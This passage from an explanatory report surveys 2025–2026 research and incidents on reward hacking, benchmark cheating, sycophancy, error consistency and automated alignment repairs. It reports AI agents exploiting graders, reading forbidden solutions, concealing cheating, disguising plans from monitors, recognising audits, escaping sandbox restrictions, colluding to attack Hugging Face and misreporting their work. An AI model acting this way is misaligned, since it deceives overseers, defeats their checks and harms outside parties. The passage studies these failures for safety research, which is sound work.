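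Thaman then made the shortcuts harder to use by moving the grader out of the agent's reach, removing files that could reveal answers, changing file names from run to run, and requiring evidence that the agent had carried out each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative fall of 87.7%, while agents solved about as many tasks as before. (The 13 standard rates average only 4.6%, so this comparison seems to include harder or longer tasks.) Each of the four measures alone cut the rate by 20% to 41.5%. If those effects had simply multiplied, the combined rate would have been about 1.3%, slightly higher than the 0.8% observed.

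This result is encouraging for anyone who runs tests, since none of the measures is technically difficult. It shows that builders can remove opportunities for models to use shortcuts. It is weaker evidence about the models themselves, which may be just as likely to use a shortcut that the builders overlooked.

### Five levels of warning

The simplest remedy would be to tell an agent not to cheat. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested this on 89 tasks from an existing set of programming and system administration problems. They copied each task's reference solution and tests into a folder that the agent could open, and installed a monitor that recorded any access to those files. The monitor detects use of this planted shortcut exactly but misses other kinds of cheating, so the measured rates are lower bounds.

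They ran five models on every task under five conditions, from no warning at all to an order not to read that particular folder.

| Model | No warning | General warning | Warned of a leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
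| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The general warning said only that the environment might contain a vulnerability and that the agent should avoid it. Roth and colleagues consider this the most realistic condition, because developers can tell an agent not to cheat but don't know which flaws it might find. The warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. The specific instructions worked much better, but developers can write them only if they already know about the flaw.

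The first two warnings lowered the cheating rate of every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its rate rose under the general warning, from 41 of 86 runs to 52 of 87, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the warning had no effect. This is therefore weak evidence that warnings make Gemini cheat more. In one run, its written reasoning included the possibility that using the reference solution would be an unintended exploit, but ended by describing it as valid problem-solving.

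The zeros are also imprecise estimates, because each model had one run per task in each condition. No accesses in 89 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

Some of the recorded accesses were also arguably not cheating. The paper describes a note in the folder as telling agents to stay out, but the note it reproduces only explains what the files are for, so an agent that was given no warning broke no explicit rule by looking. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. The first column counts this the same as silent copying, although it is much closer to what a user would want. The later columns are better evidence because those agents had been instructed not to access the files. In one run under the strictest condition, GLM-5.2 reasoned that an order not to read the files still allowed it to run them.

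### Why there is no single hacking rate

Roth and colleagues ran the four models other than Gemini on two more tests of cheating, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. Each model cheated on 78–100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks, but none cheated on more than 2% of the EvilGenie tasks. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four in the planted-folder test but the lowest on ImpossibleBench.

Much of the spread comes from differences in the options each test gives the agent. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The planted folder is a convenience that agents can ignore. Detection also differs. A monitor on a folder catches every access to it but nothing else, while human or AI judges can catch a wider range of behaviour but make mistakes. Flawed tests like those Rajan audited also give agents unintended ways to cheat.

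Even within one test, how often a model takes a shortcut depends on the kind of shortcut. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models text versions of games such as Wordle and Battleship, along with a simulated file system containing one of four kinds of shortcut. The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | Read a hidden solution | Exploited a bug in the game | Read the opponent's instructions | Tampered with the opponent's input |
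| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |

Of the 12 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs least often and tampered with its opponent's input most often, so someone who tested only one kind of shortcut could rank it first or last. These samples are small too, and Gemini's 8% appears to be two cases in 25.

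The measured rate of hacking also depends on what counts as one attempt. In the game results, a model plays three games in a row and counts as hacking if it hacks in any of them. A model that hacked in 10% of games would hack at least once in about 27% of these sequences (1 − 0.9³), assuming the games were independent. They weren't independent, because in a separate experiment with ten consecutive games, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. A test made of short, unconnected tasks would not show this pattern and could underestimate how often an agent with a long memory cheats.

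Harder tasks led to more cheating in Thaman's tests, in the planted-folder test and in most of the games. In the games, instructions that forbade hacking lowered the rate for all five models Roth and colleagues gave them to, but not to zero. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning had little effect, and Claude and Gemini hacked less under that kind of pressure.

### Searching for an answer that isn't there

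All of these tests left something for the agent to find. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed it and counted attempts to find it. Nine models worked on 20 real problems from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, with three runs per problem. Gui had removed all later versions of the code, cut off the network and made the files read-only, so an agent could only study the code and propose a repair.

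Nearly every model still looked for the official repair. Agents typically began honestly, but when they got stuck, they searched the project's history for later changes and then the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that the set-up looked like a benchmark and that such benchmarks sometimes leave the answer behind. It searched, found nothing, and went back to the task.

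Results varied widely between models. On the ten problems from the two smaller projects, MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched for the answer on nine, while Gui flagged Kimi K2.7 on only one. Gui flagged Claude Opus 4.8 on only one of all 20 problems. Both flags came from the same problem about building software, where Gui accepts that looking through the installed packages is ordinary engineering. The study includes no GPT or Gemini models.

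Gui chose problems that models solve only some of the time, and recorded whether a model showed each behaviour in at least one of three runs. The results show how widespread the behaviours are on hard problems but don't give a rate per run. Some of the flagged searches could be legitimate, since programmers look up which libraries a computer has.

Gui believes that the models learned to search in this way from training environments that did leak answers. That would fit Countdown-Code, where fewer than 200 cheating examples were enough to start a habit that spread to new problems. But Gui didn't vary any model's training, so this explanation remains untested. The study does show that hardening has a limit, since sealing the environment kept the agents from getting the answer but didn't stop most of them from trying.

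### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An error rate says nothing about whether a system fails the same way each time. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal and one that stumbles at random can fail equally often, though only the first fits the usual picture of a misaligned AI. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate the two by giving models the same task many times and splitting the error into a consistent part, called bias, and an inconsistent part, called variance:

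error = bias² + variance.

For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues score each test as 1 if the agent's program passes and 0 if it fails. If the agent passes a test in a share p of its attempts, its average score on that test is p. Its squared bias is then (1 − p)², and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, the average squared distance from a perfect score. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the variance's share of this total error.

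Two agents that each fail a tenth of all tests can have very different error-incoherence. An agent that always fails the same tenth has zero variance, so its error-incoherence is also zero. An agent that fails each test on a random tenth of its attempts has a variance of 0.09 and an error of 0.1, so its error-incoherence is 90%. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a similar split based on KL divergence.

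In one study, error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Models reason longer on harder questions, so to check whether difficulty explained the trend, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more inconsistent, although about equally accurate. The pattern could still reflect the questions more than the models, because some questions may have several wrong answers that only a long argument can make plausible. Allowing models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in most cases, so long reasoning doesn't seem to cause inconsistency by itself.

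The effect of model size was mixed. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the minimum of a function, as gradient descent does. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it over many steps.

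Averaging several answers to the same question reduces error, because the variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of answers while the bias doesn't change. Averages of up to 32 answers from o4-mini followed this rule. An agent that acts in the world often can't use averaging, because it can't repeat an irreversible action and average the results.

Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. However, they believe their tasks had almost no bias from specification errors. Where the objective is badly specified, they expect this bias to dominate as models become more capable, because the other errors shrink and it doesn't. Their findings are therefore no reason to worry less about specification errors or reward hacking, and they conclude that work on these problems matters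 more.

### Objections to the inference

*Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* criticises both the measure and the conclusion. The measure is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the errors are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly "incoherent", yet it would hardly ever go wrong and might pursue its goals very effectively. Readers could easily take the “Hot Mess” paper to mean that incoherent models can't carry out a plan, because that is what the word suggests in ordinary English.

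The critique also disputes the claim about size, arguing that larger models were equally or more consistent in most of the experiments. It adds that the small networks in the downhill-walking experiment had high bias because they lacked ability, so the result is weak evidence about a capable system with the wrong goal.

The paper also argues that we shouldn't expect AI systems to behave as optimisers without considerable effort, because systems that optimise a fixed objective are a vanishing fraction of all possible systems. But systems that produce grammatical English are also a vanishing fraction, and language models produce it. This is the car-parts objection again, applied to an argument for expecting less danger. Developers are also deliberately training AI systems to complete long tasks.

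One of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". The researchers still defend the basic approach because they think measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. They also point out that an AI with a hidden goal would show up in their measurements as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome.

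That last reply works only if the AI acts on its goal during the test. Carlsmith's schemers perform well in training and tests, so they would add nothing to either part of the error until conditions changed. The measure also doesn't directly show how consistent an agent's goals are, because it describes the consistency of outcomes. An agent that cheats on a random half of its attempts, for example, would have high variance in its results even if it cheated in the same way each time.

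The finding about length seems to describe accurately how these models err on tasks with clear answers and correct scoring. It gives some reason to expect that many failures on long tasks will be execution failures. It doesn't show how often the remaining failures come from a wrong goal, or how much damage they would do.

### Incidents without a denominator

The number of attempts observed is known in all of these studies, but it is usually missing for failures during ordinary development and use. Three incidents in a year could come from a thousand risky uses or from a billion. People also learn of incidents only when somebody notices and discloses them, so a rise in reports may reflect worse behaviour or better monitoring. A fault that a company catches before release may never become public.

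An incident can prove that a kind of failure happens outside experiments designed to produce it. With good records, investigators can also work out how it happened, as they do after air crashes. A single incident can even be evidence about how often the failure happens, if there is at least a rough upper limit on the number of attempts. If a laboratory claimed that fewer than one run in a million would break out of its test environment, a single escape in a total of only a thousand runs would be strong evidence against the claim.

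On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Results from the company's standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

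This looks like proxy optimisation on a very large scale. A thumbs-up records that an answer pleased someone, which often, but not always, means it helped them. The diagnosis is OpenAI's own, and the update combined several changes, so it is uncertain exactly how much the ratings contributed. Recovery was fairly quick because users could see the fault in ordinary conversation and complained within days, and OpenAI could restore the old version. A fault that users liked or couldn't see would presumably have lasted longer.

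**A score that depended on cheating.** METR (2026), a nonprofit group that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It reported that it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited faults in the testing software, extracted answers it wasn't meant to see, and tried to conceal this.

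The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The way evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts 20 day-long tasks, solves 6 honestly, cheats on 8 and fails 6. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, which puts its time horizon below a day, and 70% if cheating counts as success, which puts it above a day. Discarding the cheating attempts gives 50%, but from only 12 tasks. When METR discarded cheating attempts, it also lost data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. R&D World gives a confidence interval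 of 13 to 11,400 hours for the resulting estimate. METR doesn't regard any of its three estimates as a robust measurement.

METR ran a fixed set of tasks, so this case has a denominator, but it lacks a trustworthy measure of success. Counting cheats as successes can make a system look far more capable than it is. Counting them all as failures may make it look less capable, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, which must have made cheating easier to detect. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post before publication. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, left the planted folder alone in all 177 runs with a specific prohibition, which again shows how poorly results on one test predict results on another.

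**The Hugging Face intrusion.** Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during an evaluation of their hacking skills, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). An independent investigation published by METR in August found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

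METR's investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by an effort to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, more than by a plan to steal the answers. On that account, the agents attacked a real company because they were working on their score. This explanation doesn't require any hostility towards Hugging Face or a long-term plan of their own. Redwood Research, in *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just following instructions* (2026), rejected the view that the agents were simply doing what they had been told because the test was about hacking.

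The agents' motive is less certain than their actions, because investigators have to infer motives largely from what agents write, and agents don't always write down their reasons. In Thaman's benchmark, models with visible reasoning stated no rationale for 28% of their exploits. The motive also made little difference to the victim. An agent pursuing only a better score can do serious damage if it can reach real systems, and here both the agents' restraint and the barriers around the test failed.

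The 1,200 agents were in contact, so one agent's discovery could draw in hundreds of others, which the separation between agents was supposed to prevent. The 700 agents that took part are therefore statistically closer to one failure than to 700, and 58% should not be treated as a rate of misbehaviour. Estimating how often such intrusions happen would require knowing how many similar evaluations OpenAI had run, and in how many of them the agents had a way out.

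## Experiments that try to correct a missed goal

Getting a system's goal right the first time matters much less if developers can correct it later. But the correction has to work outside the test that exposed the problem, because a system can pass that test and still pursue the wrong goal elsewhere.

### A search for repairs by AI agents

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to retrain small language models that misbehaved. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking, power seeking and obeying instructions hidden in a document the model is processing (prompt injection). For each kind, they picked an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on that model in parallel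 for up to 48 hours.

Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score from a separate program and tried again. The agents shared their results. They couldn't see the test questions, and the rules barred them from using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. Another AI model read their code before each run to enforce these rules.

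For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

closed = (new result − original result) / (1 − original result).

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of its gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve. If one method closes 60%, 60% and 0% of three gaps and another closes 30% of each, the first has the higher ordinary average (40% against 30%) but the lower geometric mean (0% against 30%).

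The winning method for deception was designed to repair a model that stated a fact correctly when asked plainly, but abandoned it under pressure or when asked to continue a text containing a falsehood. An agent built pairs of training examples that differed only in whether the text's claim was true. The model had to correct the text if it said that the capital of Australia was Sydney, and carry on if it said Canberra. A model that had only learned to contradict people would fail on the true version. Moving the coin in CoinRun also separates two goals that had looked identical in training.

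The agents improved all ten models, but by very different amounts. The best method closed 82% of the gap for deception and only 26% for sycophancy.

### Results on unseen tests

Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. Each hidden benchmark tested the same kind of misbehaviour with different material, such as a new set of games for power seeking. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The gains also held when they applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

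The researchers then ran Petri, an auditing program in which one AI model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test. An AI judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. The selected methods lowered this rating for almost every failure and conversation length. Petri was a cleaner test than the hidden benchmark because the researchers had used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods.

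For two failures, they also audited methods from lower down the agents' ranking.

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle of the ranking | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

In the audit, the winner for prompt injection got 86% of the way to the safest possible rating. The winner for deception got only 28% of the way, although it closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. The two measures can differ, partly because the audit counts only the worst moment in each conversation. Still, anyone who saw only the benchmark result would have thought the deception was mostly gone.

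In both columns, audit results differed little or not at all between methods in the middle of the ranking and those at the top. Goodhart's law would predict this, but Chen and colleagues point out that four methods per failure are too few to distinguish a plateau from slow improvement. The small models may also have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn.

The fixes generalised much worse when the agents had only one benchmark to optimise. In one such run on prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two related benchmarks it closed 2% of one gap and widened the other by 12%. Three teams each optimised a single benchmark for jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help). They also made large gains on their own benchmark and almost none on the others.

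### What the repairs cost

The evaluation program rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, school mathematics or following precise instructions. In its summary of the study, Anthropic says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The paper says only that the fixes largely preserved capabilities, which fits the data better. Instruction-following scores fell under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and the mathematics score fell by 10 points in the model trained against reward hacking.

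These methods passed because the check, which used a few hundred questions per subject, could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops in instruction-following could be noise. If the ten results were independent, all ten would show a drop by chance only about once in a thousand times. Several share a starting model, so they aren't quite independent, but a real loss seems likely.

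A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. In a larger experiment, twelve agents spent a week on each of two bigger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, and tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. Chen and colleagues rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the best version that passed every check scored 21.6 out of 100, while the best rejected version scored 48.0 and was safer on nine of the ten measures. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 refused too much.

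So the agents could find much larger safety gains, but mostly by making the model less helpful. The best permitted versions lowered the average audit rating from 6.2 to 4.9 in the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 in the larger one, so a good deal of misbehaviour remained in both.

### The comparison with human researchers

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research submitted 30 ideas and could spend up to eight hours on each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, and the humans closed 20%.

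Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it also benefited from luck. The scoring rule especially penalised single attempts, since an idea got zero if it failed to improve even one benchmark or failed the check on abilities. For three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the check scored above zero. An agent whose idea scored zero could find out what had gone wrong and try again.

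In another experiment, the researchers began 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. At least for these failures, the quality of the first idea seems to have mattered less than the chance to test and revise it. Testing and revising were unusually easy here, because each attempt took half an hour and a failure harmed nobody.

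### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Sometimes developers know that their training data are flawed but can't afford to correct them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) kept the flawed answers and changed the instructions. For instance, if the answers to a set of coding problems work only for the visible test, the researchers add a request for code that passes only that test to each training prompt. They then use the trained model without this request.

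They tried this in four settings, training on example answers each time.

| What the training data taught | Instruction added in training | Result without the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code that works only for the visible test | Pass only this test | Less cheating and more correct code |
| Giving high scores to restaurant reviews that mention ambiance | Score those reviews higher | The best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy |
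| Agreeing with a user whose mathematics is always right | Behave as if the user is right | Less agreement with wrong answers, usually with slightly worse mathematics |
| Writing persuasive but abusive replies | Write a mean reply | Less abuse with four of five wordings |

In the coding experiment, every training answer contained a cheat. Even so, with two of the four wordings, the trained model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. It could still learn from the bad answers how to follow instructions and write valid code. Unrelated instructions, such as a request not to use a particular programming language, worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come simply from changing the prompt.

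Wichers and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way learns to misbehave when asked, so training does less to teach it to misbehave unasked. A simplified calculation shows why the request might help. Training on an example answer raises the log-odds of that answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose a model cheats 1% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 90% of the time when asked to cheat (invented figures). Then 1 − p is 0.99 with the ordinary prompt and 0.10 with the request, so a cheating example changes the model about a tenth as much with the request.

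This fits their finding that instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to give better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth case, no instruction made the untrained Qwen 2 model cheat, yet the method still worked on it. A weaker push at the start of training can't explain that result, though the model may have learned during training to connect cheating with the request.

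The method is also sensitive to wording. In the mathematics setting, changing the first word of one instruction from "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Preliminary results suggest that the protection weakens with longer training, and two of the six models misbehaved more often when asked to. Developers also have to know which behaviour they want to prevent, so they cannot use the method for faults that nobody has noticed.

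A more serious problem is that the behaviour may persist under other conditions. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with a prompt telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The copies later gave misaligned answers under several different prompts, including a harmless one. Misaligned answers under the original prompt are less surprising, since it describes the model as evil. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) warns that a paraphrase of the training instruction can also bring the behaviour back. As a remedy, it proposes further training in which the model learns to give its normal answers even when given the instruction.

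Developers can also try to shape what a model learns with written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of rules, then trains on the improved versions. A general rule can apply to situations that no example covers, but a model may learn the text without applying it. In the *Shallow Beliefs* experiment, for example, the training documents didn't stop reward hacking from causing broader misalignment. The researchers meant the documents to change what hacking implied about the model, much as an inoculation prompt does, so the result is only indirect evidence about rules for good conduct.

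### When the test becomes the target

A test that developers use repeatedly to choose repairs becomes a proxy, and luck alone can make a repair look better than it is. Suppose 150 repairs are equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. A fresh test of the winner would remove this overestimate.

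Chen and colleagues detected cheating by agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, or they disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three of its ranking, and none became a reported method. However, the researchers note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

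Even a new audit stops being an independent check once developers use it to decide what to change. In an early trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit using only about 2,400 training examples. The released model, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. But the search had optimised for this same audit, so the two models are probably further apart in other situations than these scores suggest.

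A model that recognises an audit can also behave well only during the audit. In the trial with Opus 4.8 and the experiments on the two larger open models, the researchers rejected versions that showed more signs of recognising the test than the original. Their judge looked for these signs in the conversation, such as a statement that the scenario was fictional. A model that recognised the test without mentioning it could pass this check. Repeated selection might then favour such a model, as it favoured Ofria's digital organisms that behaved differently when tested.

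*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even honest agents could produce flawed repairs. Much alignment research is hard to check, so a repair might look convincing and still contain an error that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then release the system with false confidence. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They also didn't test whether their repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

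### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI attributed the improvement to changes throughout training, from the initial data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning.

The developer was assessing its own product, and an outside test gave a less favourable result. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. These attacks reach a target through software it relies on. Both findings could be correct, since a model may respect limits more often in everyday work but less often in a hacking exercise.

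On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and it sometimes gave users an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on communication with users.

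The new model had improved in another respect, since it was less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult. Mint describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it from taking unauthorised actions. As with a correlated response in breeding, where selecting for one trait changes another, rewarding a model for finishing difficult tasks may also strengthen a tendency to ignore limits that stand in the way. OpenAI had reported progress on staying within scope only weeks earlier, so progress in one version doesn't guarantee the next version will keep it.

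OpenAI detected the problem before release, which is evidence that its tests can catch faults of this kind. The case can't show how many faults the tests miss, because a fault they miss doesn't lead to a cancelled release. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI will keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning for later versions. If the tests that exposed the fault also guide that training, passing them will be weaker evidence that the fault is fixed than passing new tests.

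Withholding a release also does not prevent harm that a model causes during training. On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI, running on a different model, got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run.
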